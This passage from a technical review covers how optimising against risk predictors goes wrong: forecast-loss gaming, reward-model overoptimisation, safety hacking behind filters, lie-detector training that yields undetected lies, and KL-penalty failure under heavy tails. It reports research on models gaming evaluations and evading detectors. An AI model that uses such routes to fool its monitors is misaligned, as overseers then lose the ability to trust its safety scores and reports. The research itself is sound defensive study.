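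They regard an improvement from compression as valid, though they call it a large change to the model. This is reasonable for a developer who wants to know the worst probability, because the forecast is closer to it. But compression does not improve the forecast of how often inputs reach a given score. In the example, the original line predicts that one input in 100,000 reaches a score of 2, while one in 10,000 does in the deployment set. After either flattening, the line still predicts one in 100,000 for the worst input's new score, so it underestimates the frequency by the same factor of ten.

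Jones and colleagues also forecast frequencies, the fraction of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold. Their normal-distribution baseline trailed the straight-line fit by much more when forecasting frequencies than when forecasting the worst query. They attribute this to moderate underestimates of the extreme scores becoming extreme underestimates of the frequency. A developer who checks frequencies as well as worst scores can therefore tell a straighter tail from one that is only narrower.

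### Errors that cancel at one deployment size

A forecast that is right on average for one deployment size may be right by coincidence. Schwarzer and Niekum warn that training could make the curvature term cancel the rank term for a particular number of fit scores and ratio of deployment inputs to fit inputs. The forecast might then fail if the number or the ratio changes.

In the example, with a straight tail and ten fit scores, sampling noise makes the forecast for 10,000 inputs about 0.66 points too high on average. Suppose training bends the tail just enough to cancel this bias. If the bend is roughly quadratic, its effect grows faster than the sampling bias as the extrapolation gets longer. For 1,000 inputs, the bias is +0.34 and the bend contributes about −0.23, so the forecast is about 0.1 too high. For 100,000 inputs, the bias is +0.98 and the bend contributes about −1.30, so the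 forecast is about 0.3 too low.

A developer who checked only the 10,000-input forecast would therefore underestimate the risk of a larger deployment. A loss that covers many ranks makes such a coincidence harder to produce, but only for deployment sizes up to the one used in training.

### Memorising one split

If the split between fit set and deployment set never changes, the same few inputs always determine the line. The model can then learn to respond differently to just those inputs. In the example, it only needs to raise its score on the highest-scoring prompt in the fit set. Schwarzer and Niekum saw this overfitting when they kept the split fixed.

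When each training step uses a new split, raising one input's score rarely reduces the forecast error. In the example, any one input is in the fit set in about one split in 100. In the other 99, an input whose score was raised to −2/3 is in the deployment set, where its score is far below the worst one and doesn't affect the forecast. In the password game, a given prompt is in the fit set in about one split in 21. The worst input is almost always in the deployment set, so training lowers its score at nearly every step when the forecast is too low.

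Resplitting prevents the model from memorising individual inputs, but training can still raise the risk of a whole kind of input. Suppose that the riskiest 1% of ordinary inputs all score about −1 and training raises them all to −2/3. A random fit set contains one of them on average, so the line tends to rise in new splits too. The flattening and the uniform increase also survive resplitting, because they affect both sides of the split alike.

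A related mismatch can arise if a developer deliberately trains differently on the fit inputs and the deployment inputs. Schwarzer and Niekum analyse safety training on the fit inputs alone, though they did not run it. This training could lower the line while leaving the worst deployment input as risky as before, which would make an existing underestimate larger. Training only on deployment inputs could lower their scores without lowering the line, and so make the forecast too high. In both cases, the fit scores and the deployment scores may no longer follow the same distribution, so a line through the fit scores would predict the deployment scores poorly.

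### Moving the failure to where the score does not look

The risk score in the password game depends only on the first token of the reply. Suppose that the worst deployment input makes the model give the password immediately in 87% of replies. Training reduces this to 69%, but in 59% of the remaining replies the model now gives the password a few words later. The score has fallen from 2 to 1 and matches the forecast, but the total probability of a leak is still 87%.

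This fault is in the score, so a better line or a new split cannot correct it. A rule that training may lower scores but never raise them cannot correct it either, because no score has risen. New prompts will not expose the fault if the developer scores them in the same way. Schwarzer and Niekum found no such leaks in their trained models.

The score for toxic prompts has a similar limit because it measures only the chance that a reply opens with an offensive word. In one set of runs, training lowered that chance by tens of orders of magnitude in models that could no longer give usable replies. The score would also miss an insult in the second sentence. A model has more room to move its failures outside the score when the score covers less of its behaviour, and a score quick enough to compute at every training step will often cover little.

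### A training run without protection

Schwarzer and Niekum trained the smallest Qwen3 model in the password game, with five random seeds, to test whether the forecast error can fall while the risk rises. They included a KL penalty for moving away from the original model, but did nothing specifically to stop training from raising risk scores. The squared forecast error on held-out passwords fell from 2.9 to 0.33, so the typical miss shrank from about 1.7 orders of magnitude to about 0.6. Meanwhile, the highest held-out leak probability rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5.

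Memorisation alone cannot explain this result, because the passwords were new to the model, so some of the change must have been general. The increase in risk may account for all of the improvement. For a fixed misfit in ψ, the log-probability error is proportional to the size of the worst case's log-probability. That log-probability rose from −2.2 to −0.6 (natural logarithms), which alone would divide the squared error by about 13. The measured error fell only about ninefold. This estimate is rough because it uses averages over seeds, but it gives no clear sign that the line fitted the tail better than before.

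The comparison run used the same recipe plus a mask that lets a score's gradient through only when following it would lower that score. The result was reversed, with the highest leak probability falling to about three in a trillion and the squared forecast error rising from 2.9 to 6.36. Part of that increase may come from the units, which magnify errors at such low probabilities. Schwarzer and Niekum's later recipe, which also used the mask, lowered both the risk and the error, which ended at 0.070.

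It would be wrong to read the difference between 0.33 and 0.070 as the effect of the mask, and Schwarzer and Niekum say so. They name three other differences between the recipes:

- The earlier one kept each password's split fixed, while the later one drew a new split at every step.
- Training lasted 50 steps in the earlier recipe and 200 in the later one.
- Between full rescorings, the earlier recipe tracked only 200 high-scoring prompts, all from the deployment side, and it refreshed the list every ten steps instead of every five.

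The two earlier runs differ only in the mask, so they are the better evidence about risk. The comparison does not include a run with fresh splits and no mask, so it is unclear whether resplitting alone would have prevented the increase in leaks, though nothing in the loss guarantees that it would. The evidence also comes from one small model in one artificial game. It shows that the failure can happen under a KL penalty, but not how often it would happen elsewhere.

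### The same fault in finance

Banks have long faced a similar problem with value at risk, the loss that a portfolio exceeds only with a given probability, such as 1%, over a given period. In *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management*, Basak and Shapiro (2001) model an investor who maximises expected utility under a value-at-risk limit, which requires final wealth to stay above a floor with a probability of at least 99%. The investor insures against moderately bad outcomes, just enough to end at the floor, and leaves the worst 1% uninsured because insurance against them costs the most. Paying for this insurance leaves the investor poorer in the worst outcomes than without the limit. For a standard class of preferences and constant market conditions, Basak and Shapiro prove that expected extreme losses are at least as large with the limit as without it.

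A forecastability loss that counts only the one-in-10,000 score has the same gap, because it does not directly restrict rarer inputs. Basak and Shapiro's remedy is to replace the limit on the probability of losses below the floor with a limit on their expected size, weighted by market prices. The investor then buys partial insurance against the worst outcomes and loses less in them than an investor with no limit. The problem with the probability limit is more serious in some markets than in others. Berkelaar, Cumperayot and Kouwenberg found that value-at-risk management tends to reduce market volatility but in some cases makes extreme losses more likely. Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2013) found that the possibility of sudden price jumps leads the investor to insure more fully, which eases the problem.

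### How to recognise each route

A developer who sees the forecast error fall can look for the following signs, most of which require comparison with scores from before training.

| Route | Effect on the loss | Effect on risk | Sign that reveals it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raising the top fit scores | Can fall to zero | Ordinary inputs become riskier; the worst case stays the same | Higher fit scores than before training |
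| Lowering the lower fit scores | Can fall to zero | Some ordinary inputs become safer; the worst case stays the same | A steeper line with an unchanged worst deployment score |
| Raising every score | Unchanged in ψ; falls in log-probability | Rises everywhere | Higher typical and worst leak probabilities; a constant forecast of certain failure does as well as the line |
| Flattening towards the worst score | Falls with the square of the compression | Ordinary inputs become much riskier | A higher median score; no better forecast of frequencies |
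| Flattening from above | Falls in ψ; may rise in log-probability | Falls | A lower worst score; no better forecast of frequencies |
| Cancelling errors | Falls at one deployment size | Need not change | Errors return for other deployment sizes or numbers of fit scores |
| Memorising one split | Falls on that split | The memorised inputs become riskier; the worst case stays the same | The error returns when the developer splits the inputs again |
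| Moving the failure | Can fall to zero | Stays the same | Failures in complete replies that the score misses |

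## Training or selecting for low predicted risk

Developers try to lower the predicted risk more often than they try to improve the prediction. They can sample several replies from a model and return the one a predictor rates safest, or they can train the model by reinforcing the replies with the best ratings. Both methods favour safe replies, but also replies whose risk the predictor underestimates.

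### The safest-looking of many candidates

Manheim and Garrabrant's model of noisy selection shows how large the second effect can be. In their model, half of the winner's lead is noise. Suppose a program draws 1,000 candidate replies and keeps the one with the lowest predicted risk. Each reply's predicted risk is its true risk plus an error. Assume that true risk and error are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1, and that the error averages zero. Variances of independent quantities add, so the predicted risk has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41.

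The lowest of 1,000 independent draws from a normal distribution lies on average 3.24 standard deviations below the mean. The chosen reply therefore looks 3.24 × 1.41 = 4.6 points safer than the average reply, where a point is one standard deviation of true risk. To find out how much of this is real, one can use a formula that Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give for rewards and that works equally well for risks:

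expected true risk = average risk + (predicted risk − average risk) × V_true / (V_true + V_error),

where V_true and V_error are the variances of true risk and error. With equal variances the fraction is one half. The chosen reply is really about 2.3 points safer than average, and the other 2.3 points are a lucky error.

| Candidates | How much safer the winner looks | How much safer it is | With a perfect predictor |
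|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 3.9 |

The less accurate the predictor, the more it overstates the safety of the reply with the lowest predicted risk, and the less safe that reply actually is. If the predictor's error has twice the spread of the true risk, the safest-looking of 1,000 replies looks 7.2 points safer than average but is only 1.4 points safer. If the error has half the spread of the true risk, that reply looks 3.6 points safer and is 2.9 points safer.

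A developer who knows the two variances can correct the estimate, though this doesn't change which reply is selected. In this model, drawing more candidates keeps lowering the true risk of the selected reply, though more slowly than its predicted risk. This can fail if the model's assumptions don't hold, for example if the errors have heavier tails than the true risk, or if the predictor is less accurate on the unusual replies that a long search turns up.

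### Where the true score peaks

Much of the quantitative evidence comes from reward models, which predict how much people would like a reply. A high reward corresponds to a low predicted risk. Gao and colleagues did the foundational work measuring how optimisation against such a model goes wrong.

Human judgements at every stage of optimisation would have cost too much, so Gao and colleagues replaced the human judges with a reward model with 6 billion parameters. They defined its score, the gold score, as the truth. They used this model to label the better reply in each of 100,000 pairs, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these labels to serve as proxies.

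They then optimised a GPT-3 language model against the proxies in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n replies and the program returns the one with the highest proxy score. In reinforcement learning, training changes the model itself so that it is more likely to write replies with high proxy scores.

The gold score first rose and later fell while the proxy score went on rising. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the initial model, and R the gain in the average gold score. Two formulas fitted the results:

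best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d).

The coefficients α and β are fitted to the data and differ between the two methods. This β is unrelated to the penalty weight of the same name. Roughly, α measures how much optimisation helps at first, and β measures how quickly the benefit wears off. R peaks where its slope is zero.

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
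| Distance d at the peak | α/(2β) | exp(α/β − 1) |
| Gain at the peak | α²/(4β) | β × exp(α/β − 1) |
| Distance at which the whole gain is lost | α/β | exp(α/β) |

Because the KL divergence is d², the gain from best-of-n falls to zero at four times the KL divergence at which it peaks, and the gain from reinforcement learning falls to zero at about 7.4 times.

A developer can estimate where the true gain R peaks without selecting past that point. For best-of-n, R/d = α − βd, so measuring R at two values of d is enough to estimate α and β. Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, which is log n − (n − 1)/n for best-of-n, so d is about 1.18 for 10 candidates and 1.90 for 100. Suppose the true gain is 0.83 with 10 candidates and 1.00 with 100. Then R/d is 0.703 and 0.526, which gives α of about 1 and β of about 0.25. The gain therefore peaks at about d = 2, or about 150 candidates. Choosing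 from 60,000 candidates would reduce it to about 0.66, even though it rose between the two measurements.

Extrapolation of this kind passed one real test. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 candidates, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. But the method needs some true scores, because the proxy score alone gives no sign of the peak. The gold model supplied these at little cost in the experiment, whereas a developer would have to pay for trustworthy judgements of real outputs.

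Gao and colleagues attribute β mostly to extremal Goodhart, because optimisation moves the replies away from those on which the proxy was accurate. The selection effect calculated above can make the gold score rise more slowly than the proxy score, but it cannot make the gold score fall. Consistent with their explanation, β shrank steadily as the proxy grew. A proxy trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons was hardly better than chance. A larger language model (6 billion parameters instead of 1.2 billion) gained less from optimisation but peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

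Reinforcement learning also uses far more KL divergence than the other method for the same change in gold score, so a KL limit that is safe for one method is a poor guide to a safe limit for the other. Adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning had about the same effect on the gold score as stopping earlier.

The formulas were chosen by trial rather than derived from a theory. The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it probably fails near the starting point. The gold model is a stand-in for people, and the measured decline doesn't include any gap between its labels and what people want. The models were also too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and Gao and colleagues warn that the trends may not hold for models that can.

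### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the peak depends on the amount of data used to train the proxy. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes one. In its theoretical model, the true rewards of possible replies are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and the developer learns about them only from M pairwise comparisons.

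Two limits then apply to the gain. A model within a KL divergence K of the original cannot gain more than σ√(2K) on average. The data set the other limit. M comparisons involve at most 2M different replies and give no information about the rest. If a fraction p of the possible replies suits a given prompt, the developer can at best pick the winner among about 2pM replies. Together,

gain ≤ σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

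Aouad and colleagues also construct a set of comparisons and a method for using it that together achieve a gain within a factor of about √2 of this limit when K and the amount of data are large.

The useful KL divergence therefore grows only with the logarithm of the data. Collecting ten times as many comparisons raises its limit by about 2.3. In best-of-n, the KL divergence is close to log n − 1, so the useful number of candidates grows at most in proportion to the number of comparisons. The gain grows even more slowly. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(log M) by only 40%.

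To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained each proxy on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, then had it choose among up to 8,192 replies to each of 128 new prompts. For each amount of data, they recorded the highest average gold score reached at any number of candidates. A straight line in √(log M) explained 97–99% of the variation in this peak with noise-free labels, and about 95–96% when random noise had changed a third of the labels.

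The evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for this exact formula. For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, log M explained 99.0% of the variation without the square root and 99.2% with it, and the difference was not statistically significant. Growth in proportion to √M explained only 80%, and growth in proportion to M only 57%.

The re-examination shows that a peak in the original curves is specific to the proxy, not a property of the optimisation method, and that it moves when the developer collects more data. But Aouad and colleagues did not refit the two formulas from 2022 or do any reinforcement learning. They tested best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled replies that imitates training with a KL penalty, so the curve for reinforcement learning still rests on the older evidence.

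Their theory also predicts that the average true score will level off rather than fall as the search widens, because it assumes an ideal proxy, which gives each reply its expected reward given the data. When a real system's true score falls, its proxy must be worse than the ideal one for the same data.

### Safety hacking behind a filter

In many systems, a safety model first rejects the outputs it rates as unsafe, and a reward model then picks the best of those that remain. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) shows that this arrangement can still fail, even though the reward model does not select for low predicted risk. The paper defines *safety hacking* as the choice of an output that passes the safety model but is unsafe.

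The filter accepts both truly safe outputs and false positives, which are unsafe outputs misclassified as safe. The program draws N candidates and selects the accepted one with the highest reward score. As N grows, the accepted set contains more of both kinds. For large N, the average reward score of each kind hardly affects which kind is selected. The selection depends on how often each kind gets a very high score (the upper tail of its score distribution).

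According to Wachi and colleagues, the probability of safety hacking goes to 1 if, above some reward threshold that may rise with N, the expected number of safe candidates goes to zero while the expected number of false positives grows without limit. In the simplest case, 1% of all outputs are false positives that outscore every safe output. A program that draws 100 candidates then returns an unsafe one with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. With 500 candidates, the probability is about 99%.

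A more accurate filter delays this outcome but may not prevent it. If one output in 10,000 is a false positive of this kind, sampling about 30,000 candidates gives a 95% chance of choosing an unsafe one. The filter's average error is tiny in this example, and so is the reward model's if it overrates the unsafe output only slightly. Good average accuracy on a test set therefore does not rule out safety hacking.

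A toy simulation illustrates the role of the tails:

| Kind of output | Share of candidates | True reward | Spread of the reward model's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe and accepted | 39% | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Unsafe but accepted | 1% | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Rejected | 60% | 0.5 | 0.2 |

Among 8,192 candidates, about 3,200 are safe and accepted, and the highest-scoring of these gets a reward of about 1.5. About 82 are false positives, meaning unsafe but accepted, and the reward model's errors on them vary so much that the highest-scoring one gets about 2.6. The measured rate of safety hacking rose from 2.3% with one candidate to 99.96% with 8,192, and the average true reward fell from 0.79 to 0.20. When Wachi and colleagues gave the safe outputs and the false positives the same error spread, safety hacking disappeared by 32 candidates, so a large search is harmful here only because the reward model makes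 larger errors on the unsafe outputs.

The effect was much smaller with real models. Wachi and colleagues collected 714 prompts from three sets of harmful requests and sampled 256 replies to each from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, filtered the replies, and a separate classifier from the HarmBench benchmark judged which were truly unsafe. With the Beaver reward model, the rate of safety hacking among returned replies rose from 9.1% with one candidate to 13.4% with 256. With the Skywork reward model, it fell to 6.8%.

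The prompts, replies and filter decisions were the same in both runs, so the difference must come from how the reward models ranked the accepted replies. With 256 candidates, 1.6% of returned replies were unsafe with either reward model because the filter had accepted only unsafe ones. In a further 11.7% of cases with Beaver and 5.3% with Skywork, the filter had also accepted safe replies, but the reward model scored an unsafe one highest. With a second filter, Google's ShieldGemma, the increase with Beaver was smaller, from 12.1% to 14.8%.

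These figures support the mechanism but do not justify predicting near-certain failure. The HarmBench classifier makes mistakes, the prompts were all adversarial, and 256 candidates are far from the limit the theorem describes. For Skywork, the safe replies had the heavier observed tail, but a finite sample cannot show whether this would hold in a larger search.

Wachi and colleagues also study a remedy. They replace the choice of the single best reply with a random draw that favours high rewards but stays within a limited chi-squared divergence (a distance based on squared probability ratios) of the accepted replies. If a share κ of accepted replies is unsafe and the divergence is at most C, then the share of unsafe replies in the draw is at most

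κ + √(C × κ(1 − κ)),

however many candidates the program samples. The guarantee is loose. With κ = 1% and C = 1, it still permits an unsafe share of 11%. In the toy problem it permits about 34%, although the measured rate stayed near 2%. The remedy cannot remove the false positives that the filter has already accepted, and it does not always help. With Skywork and 256 candidates, safety hacking was more frequent under the remedy (8.7%) than under ordinary selection (6.8%).

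### Training with a lie detector

Selection leaves the model unchanged, but training on a predictor's ratings can shift the model towards outputs that the predictor misjudges. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) tested when this happens. Their detector uses a language model's internal activations to estimate whether a reply is a lie.

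They built a data set of about 65,000 questions, each with background facts, a truthful answer and a deceptive one. They trained the detector on 5% of the examples, for which they assumed they had expensive, reliable labels. The detector then helped to label the rest. In the simulated labelling, a truthful answer scored 1, a lie the detector caught scored −1, and a lie it missed scored 2. This imitates human judges who like a deceptive answer unless someone alerts them to the deception. With these scores, the simulated judges would choose an undetected lie over the truth about 73% of the time.

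The labels were then used to train an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 by one of two methods. In GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, the model writes several replies to each question. A reward model trained on the labels scores the replies, and training reinforces those that score above the group's average. In DPO (direct preference optimisation), the model learns directly from the fixed pairs of answers, without generating its own. Another language model, GPT-4o, judged which of the trained model's replies to new questions were deceptive, and agreed with human judges 91% of the time.

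With GRPO, how often the trained model deceived depended sharply on the detector's accuracy. 8% of its replies were deceptive when the detector caught 95% of lies, compared with 93% when it caught 57%. The change came at a detection rate of roughly 70–75%, below which more than 85% of replies were deceptive. The deceptive replies nearly always passed the detector used in training, so a developer relying on that detector would have concluded that the model was almost always honest.

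The incentive to lie doesn't explain this threshold by itself. If the detector catches a share t of lies and the model cannot tell which ones, a lie scores 2(1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t points on average. Lying then scores higher than telling the truth only if t is below one third. The GRPO models became deceptive at detection rates about twice as high. They must therefore have learned to produce mainly lies that the detector misses, as in the selection of false positives behind a filter.

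DPO led to much less deception than GRPO. When the detector caught 82% of lies, 15% of replies were deceptive, and the share stayed below 25% at realistic detection rates. It rose gradually as the detector got worse, roughly in line with how often the deceptive reply was labelled as the better one. Cundy and Gleave attribute the difference to exploration. GRPO gives the model feedback on many of its own replies, including any that get past the detector, while DPO gives it only one labelled pair per question.

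The strength of the KL penalty mattered most when the detector was mediocre. With GRPO and a detector that caught about 70% of lies, a penalty weight below 0.05 led to undetected lies in about 90% of replies, and the share of deceptive replies fell towards zero as the weight increased. The penalty made much less difference with a detector that caught about 91%. Changing the weight had no significant effect with DPO.

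Cundy and Gleave recommend detectors that catch more than 90% of lies, training methods that explore little, and a strong KL penalty for moving away from an honest reference model. These conditions may be hard to meet. Developers often set the detection threshold to avoid false alarms, which lowers the share of lies caught, and reasoning models now tend to be trained with weak KL penalties. A stronger reward model, trained directly on the true point values, generally led to more deception at the same detection rate. Larger models may also need fewer examples to learn what a detector misses.

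The experiments used one data set and simulated judges, and the models were small and had already been trained to be honest, so the exact thresholds will probably differ in other settings. The experiments still show that training with a lie detector does not always produce hidden lies, and that a fairly accurate detector is not always enough to prevent them.

### A predictor used only as a veto

A more radical approach keeps the predictor's ratings out of training altogether. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system in which a predictor estimates the probability that a candidate action or answer would cause a specified harm. The system withholds the output if the estimated odds of harm exceed the odds of harm from giving no answer by more than a set margin. The predictor is trained only to explain a fixed set of data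 and is never rewarded for what happens after someone uses its predictions.

The last condition matters because a developer who kept whichever version of a predictor led to the best results in use could favour one that slants its estimates to steer events. Such a predictor might also understate the harm of actions that serve its ends. Bengio and colleagues argue that if predictors are not rewarded for the results of their use, training does not favour dangerous ones and could produce one only by accident.

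They express the argument as a bound:

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

Before training, R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group of predictors that fit the data about equally well. C is the greatest factor by which training raises that share. If one predictor in a billion were dangerous at every level of fit, and training could raise that share at most a thousandfold, the probability would be at most one in a million.

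The numbers in this example are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. The proof assumes a limit on C. The argument for a small R is that serious harm would require many coordinated underestimates, which a predictor is unlikely to make by chance. This argument also assumes that nobody has slanted the data or the predictor's initial beliefs towards a harmful result. The work is theoretical and includes no experiments on a working system.

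The limits of Bengio and colleagues' guarantee matter more for the selection effect. The guarantee concerns a predictor that is itself misaligned. It does not cover hostile queries, the safety of agents built around the predictor, or mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. Such mistakes are enough for safety hacking. In the toy problem of Wachi and colleagues, the filter had no aims and learned nothing from the search, and the program still came to choose an unsafe output almost every time. A search can also find and combine underestimates that the predictor made independently, so the harm does not depend on coordination within the predictor.

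Whether a veto avoids the problem therefore depends on what chooses the outputs that reach it and what happens to those that pass. If the system makes one attempt and gives no answer after a veto, the veto can only lower the number of unsafe outputs. Repeated attempts weaken the veto even if nothing ranks the results. Suppose a filter catches 99% of unsafe outputs, and the model writes only unsafe outputs in response to a certain request. One attempt gets an unsafe output through 1% of the time, but a program that tries up to 100 times succeeds in 63% of cases. In the ShieldGemma experiment, the system returned no reply in 14% of cases with one candidate and in only 1% with 256.

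If a reward model then ranks the accepted outputs, the result depends on which tail is heavier, as with Beaver and Skywork. The design of Bengio and colleagues allows the code around the predictor to rank outputs as well as veto them, provided that its criteria are explicit and audited. If the code ranked outputs by predicted risk, the calculation for the safest-looking of many candidates would apply again.

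An agent that revises its plan after each veto might find the predictor's mistakes faster than independent sampling does. Wachi and colleagues raise this possibility but do not test it. If a developer trains the agent on the veto's decisions, for instance by reinforcing the plans that pass, the predictor becomes a training target again. The conditions that mattered for the lie detector would then matter for the veto, even though the predictor's score was never used directly as a reward.

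## Penalties for moving away from the original model

When a developer trains a model against a risk predictor, the usual safeguard is a KL penalty. In the lie-detector experiments, a strong penalty greatly reduced deception even with a mediocre detector. How well a penalty works elsewhere depends largely on how big the predictor's rare errors are.

Most of the theory is about rewards, but it also applies to risk if we treat reward as negative risk. The error, proxy reward minus true reward, is then true risk minus predicted risk.

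### The best model under a KL penalty

For rewards, the objective is the expected proxy reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model. The model that maximises it reweights the reference model's outputs:

new probability = reference probability × exp(reward/β) / Z,

where Z is the average of exp(reward/β) over the reference model's outputs, and dividing by it makes the probabilities sum to 1. To see why this is the best model, call it π*. Writing out the KL divergence shows that for any model π, the objective equals

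β log Z − β × KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term is the same for every π. The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when π equals π*.

With β = 1, if one reply scores five points more than another, its probability relative to the other is multiplied by e⁵, or about 148. With β = 0.5, the factor is about 22,000. The factor is the same whether the five points come from a safer reply or from a prediction error.

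*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) describes the penalty's main purpose as limiting the consequences of the reward model's errors. The penalty keeps the model's outputs similar to those on which the developer trained the reward model, where the errors should be small. Under the formula, a reply that the reference model writes once in a billion times needs a score about 21β points higher to become as likely as a common one, because log(10⁹) is about 21. The required advantage grows only with the logarithm of the reply's rarity, so the penalty fails if the reward model overrates some rare replies by much more than that.

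### A small divergence and a huge score

Suppose that the proxy reward has a Pareto tail of index 3 under the reference model, so that a share x⁻³ of outputs scores above x, for any x of at least 1. The average score is 1.5, and one output in 10¹⁸ scores above a million. A new model gives these extreme outputs a total probability of 0.1% and otherwise behaves like the reference model. Raising the total probability of a set of outputs from q to α in this way costs

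KL = α log(α/q) + (1 − α) log[(1 − α)/(1 − q)].

Here that is 0.001 × log(10¹⁵) − 0.001, or about 0.03 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms). The average proxy reward rises by about 1,500, because 0.1% of outputs now score above a million. The change therefore improves the penalised objective for any β below about 45,000.

With an exponential tail, the penalty for the same change is far larger. If a share e⁻ˣ of outputs scores above x, the reference probability of a score above a million is e⁻¹'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰. Moving 0.1% of the probability there adds about 1,000 nats of KL divergence and raises the average reward by about 1,000, so the reward net of the penalty increases only if β is below 1.

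Kwa and colleagues prove a general version of this contrast. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the share of outputs scoring above x eventually shrinks more slowly than any exponential. For any heavy-tailed reward with a finite average, another distribution can have an arbitrarily high average and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the original. To construct one, they give outputs scoring above a threshold t a total probability of c/t. As t grows, the KL divergence falls to zero, but the average still rises by at least c. In the Pareto example, giving scores above a billion a total probability of one in a million raises the average by 1,500, with a KL divergence of only 0.00005 nats.

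The result also applies to language models because the reward depends only on the finished text. If the heavy tail comes from the error and the true reward has a light tail, the average true reward can fail to improve as the KL divergence goes to zero. Kwa and colleagues call this failure catastrophic Goodhart.

The theorem shows that such models exist, but training may not find them. Reinforcement learning improves a model using outputs the model samples, and a billion replies sampled from the reference model would almost certainly not include a one-in-10¹⁸ output. Training would have to approach such outputs through less extreme ones. Kwa and colleagues think that with a fixed β, the proxy reward and the KL divergence are more likely to grow together, which may let the true reward grow too.

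They consider the failure more likely when a developer adjusts β during training to hold the KL divergence at a fixed target. They imagine a model that can vary the quality of its ordinary replies, how often it exploits the reward model, and how extreme the exploits are. To make the exploits more extreme without exceeding the target, training must make ordinary replies worse or exploits less frequent. Once the average proxy reward is large, making ordinary replies worse reduces the reward far less than exploiting less often does.

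A bounded reward cannot have a heavy tail. A classifier's estimated probability of harm always lies between 0 and 1, but the logarithm of that probability has no lower limit. Clipping an unbounded score bounds it but discards differences beyond the limit. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, which has no incentive to take account of huge profits or losses if the developer clips them. Clipping a risk score would likewise give a catastrophe the same score as a moderate failure.

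### Light tails and independent errors

Kwa and colleagues also state a favourable result. If the error and the true reward are light-tailed and independent, and the true reward has no upper limit, then the average true reward of the best penalised model grows without limit as β goes to zero. The reweighting formula suggests why:

exp[(true reward + error)/β] = exp(true reward/β) × exp(error/β).

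When the two are independent, the second factor averages out, and the true reward shifts exactly as it would with a perfect predictor at the same β. This argument requires Z to be finite, which holds at every β for normal tails but only at large enough β for exponential tails.

Independence is a strong assumption, and Kwa and colleagues say it seems to fail in practice. They also show that it is not enough for the error to average zero at every level of true reward. In their example, true reward is normally distributed, and the proxy is exact except for outputs whose true reward is within one standard deviation of the average, where it has large random errors. As selection for high proxy scores becomes stricter, almost all the selected outputs come from that middle group, because they have the largest positive errors. The average true reward then stays within one standard deviation of its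 starting point, even though all the tails are light.

The tail of the errors also matters when a program selects outputs without training, by keeping only those whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the errors are independent of the true reward, and their tail is sufficiently heavier than the true reward's, raising the threshold eventually brings the average true reward back to the reference level. The average true reward instead rises without limit if the errors are independent and their tail shrinks faster than any exponential.

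Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, to find out which case applies in practice. They used both models to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and the larger one to score 16,000 texts generated by a Llama chat model. The rewards looked approximately normally distributed, except for the larger model's scores for random tokens, which were ambiguous.

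Sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, so they also used an optimiser to search for high-reward sequences. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for the chat model's own texts, but the chat model's log-probability for it was about −1,340. A model that produced this sequence 1% of the time would be 13.35 nats from the chat model and gain only about 0.02 points of average reward. The search therefore found no way to gain a large reward while staying close to the chat model, as is possible in the Pareto example.

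This is moderately reassuring about those two reward models, but a stronger search might still find a heavy tail, and a light-tailed reward suggests but does not prove that the error is light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues did not test harm classifiers or forecasts of rare failures.

Light tails also don't explain the results of Gao and colleagues, whose gold scores fell under strong optimisation. Errors that were light-tailed and independent of the true reward would have let those scores keep rising. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors depended on the true reward, so that optimising for high error also selected for features people dislike. They say the reward models in those experiments may instead have had heavier tails than the open ones.

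### A penalty on squared probability ratios

The chi-squared divergence gives a larger penalty than the KL divergence when a rare output becomes common. It is the average of (w − 1)² over the reference model's outputs, where w is the ratio of an output's new probability to its reference probability. If an output becomes 1,000 times as likely, it contributes about seven times its new probability to the KL divergence and about 1,000 times its new probability to the chi-squared divergence.

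A short derivation shows what this achieves. The change in the average error equals the average of (w − 1) × error over the reference model's outputs. Since w − 1 averages zero, subtracting the mean from the error leaves this value unchanged. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the product of the two root mean squares, so

|change in average error| ≤ σ × √(chi-squared divergence),

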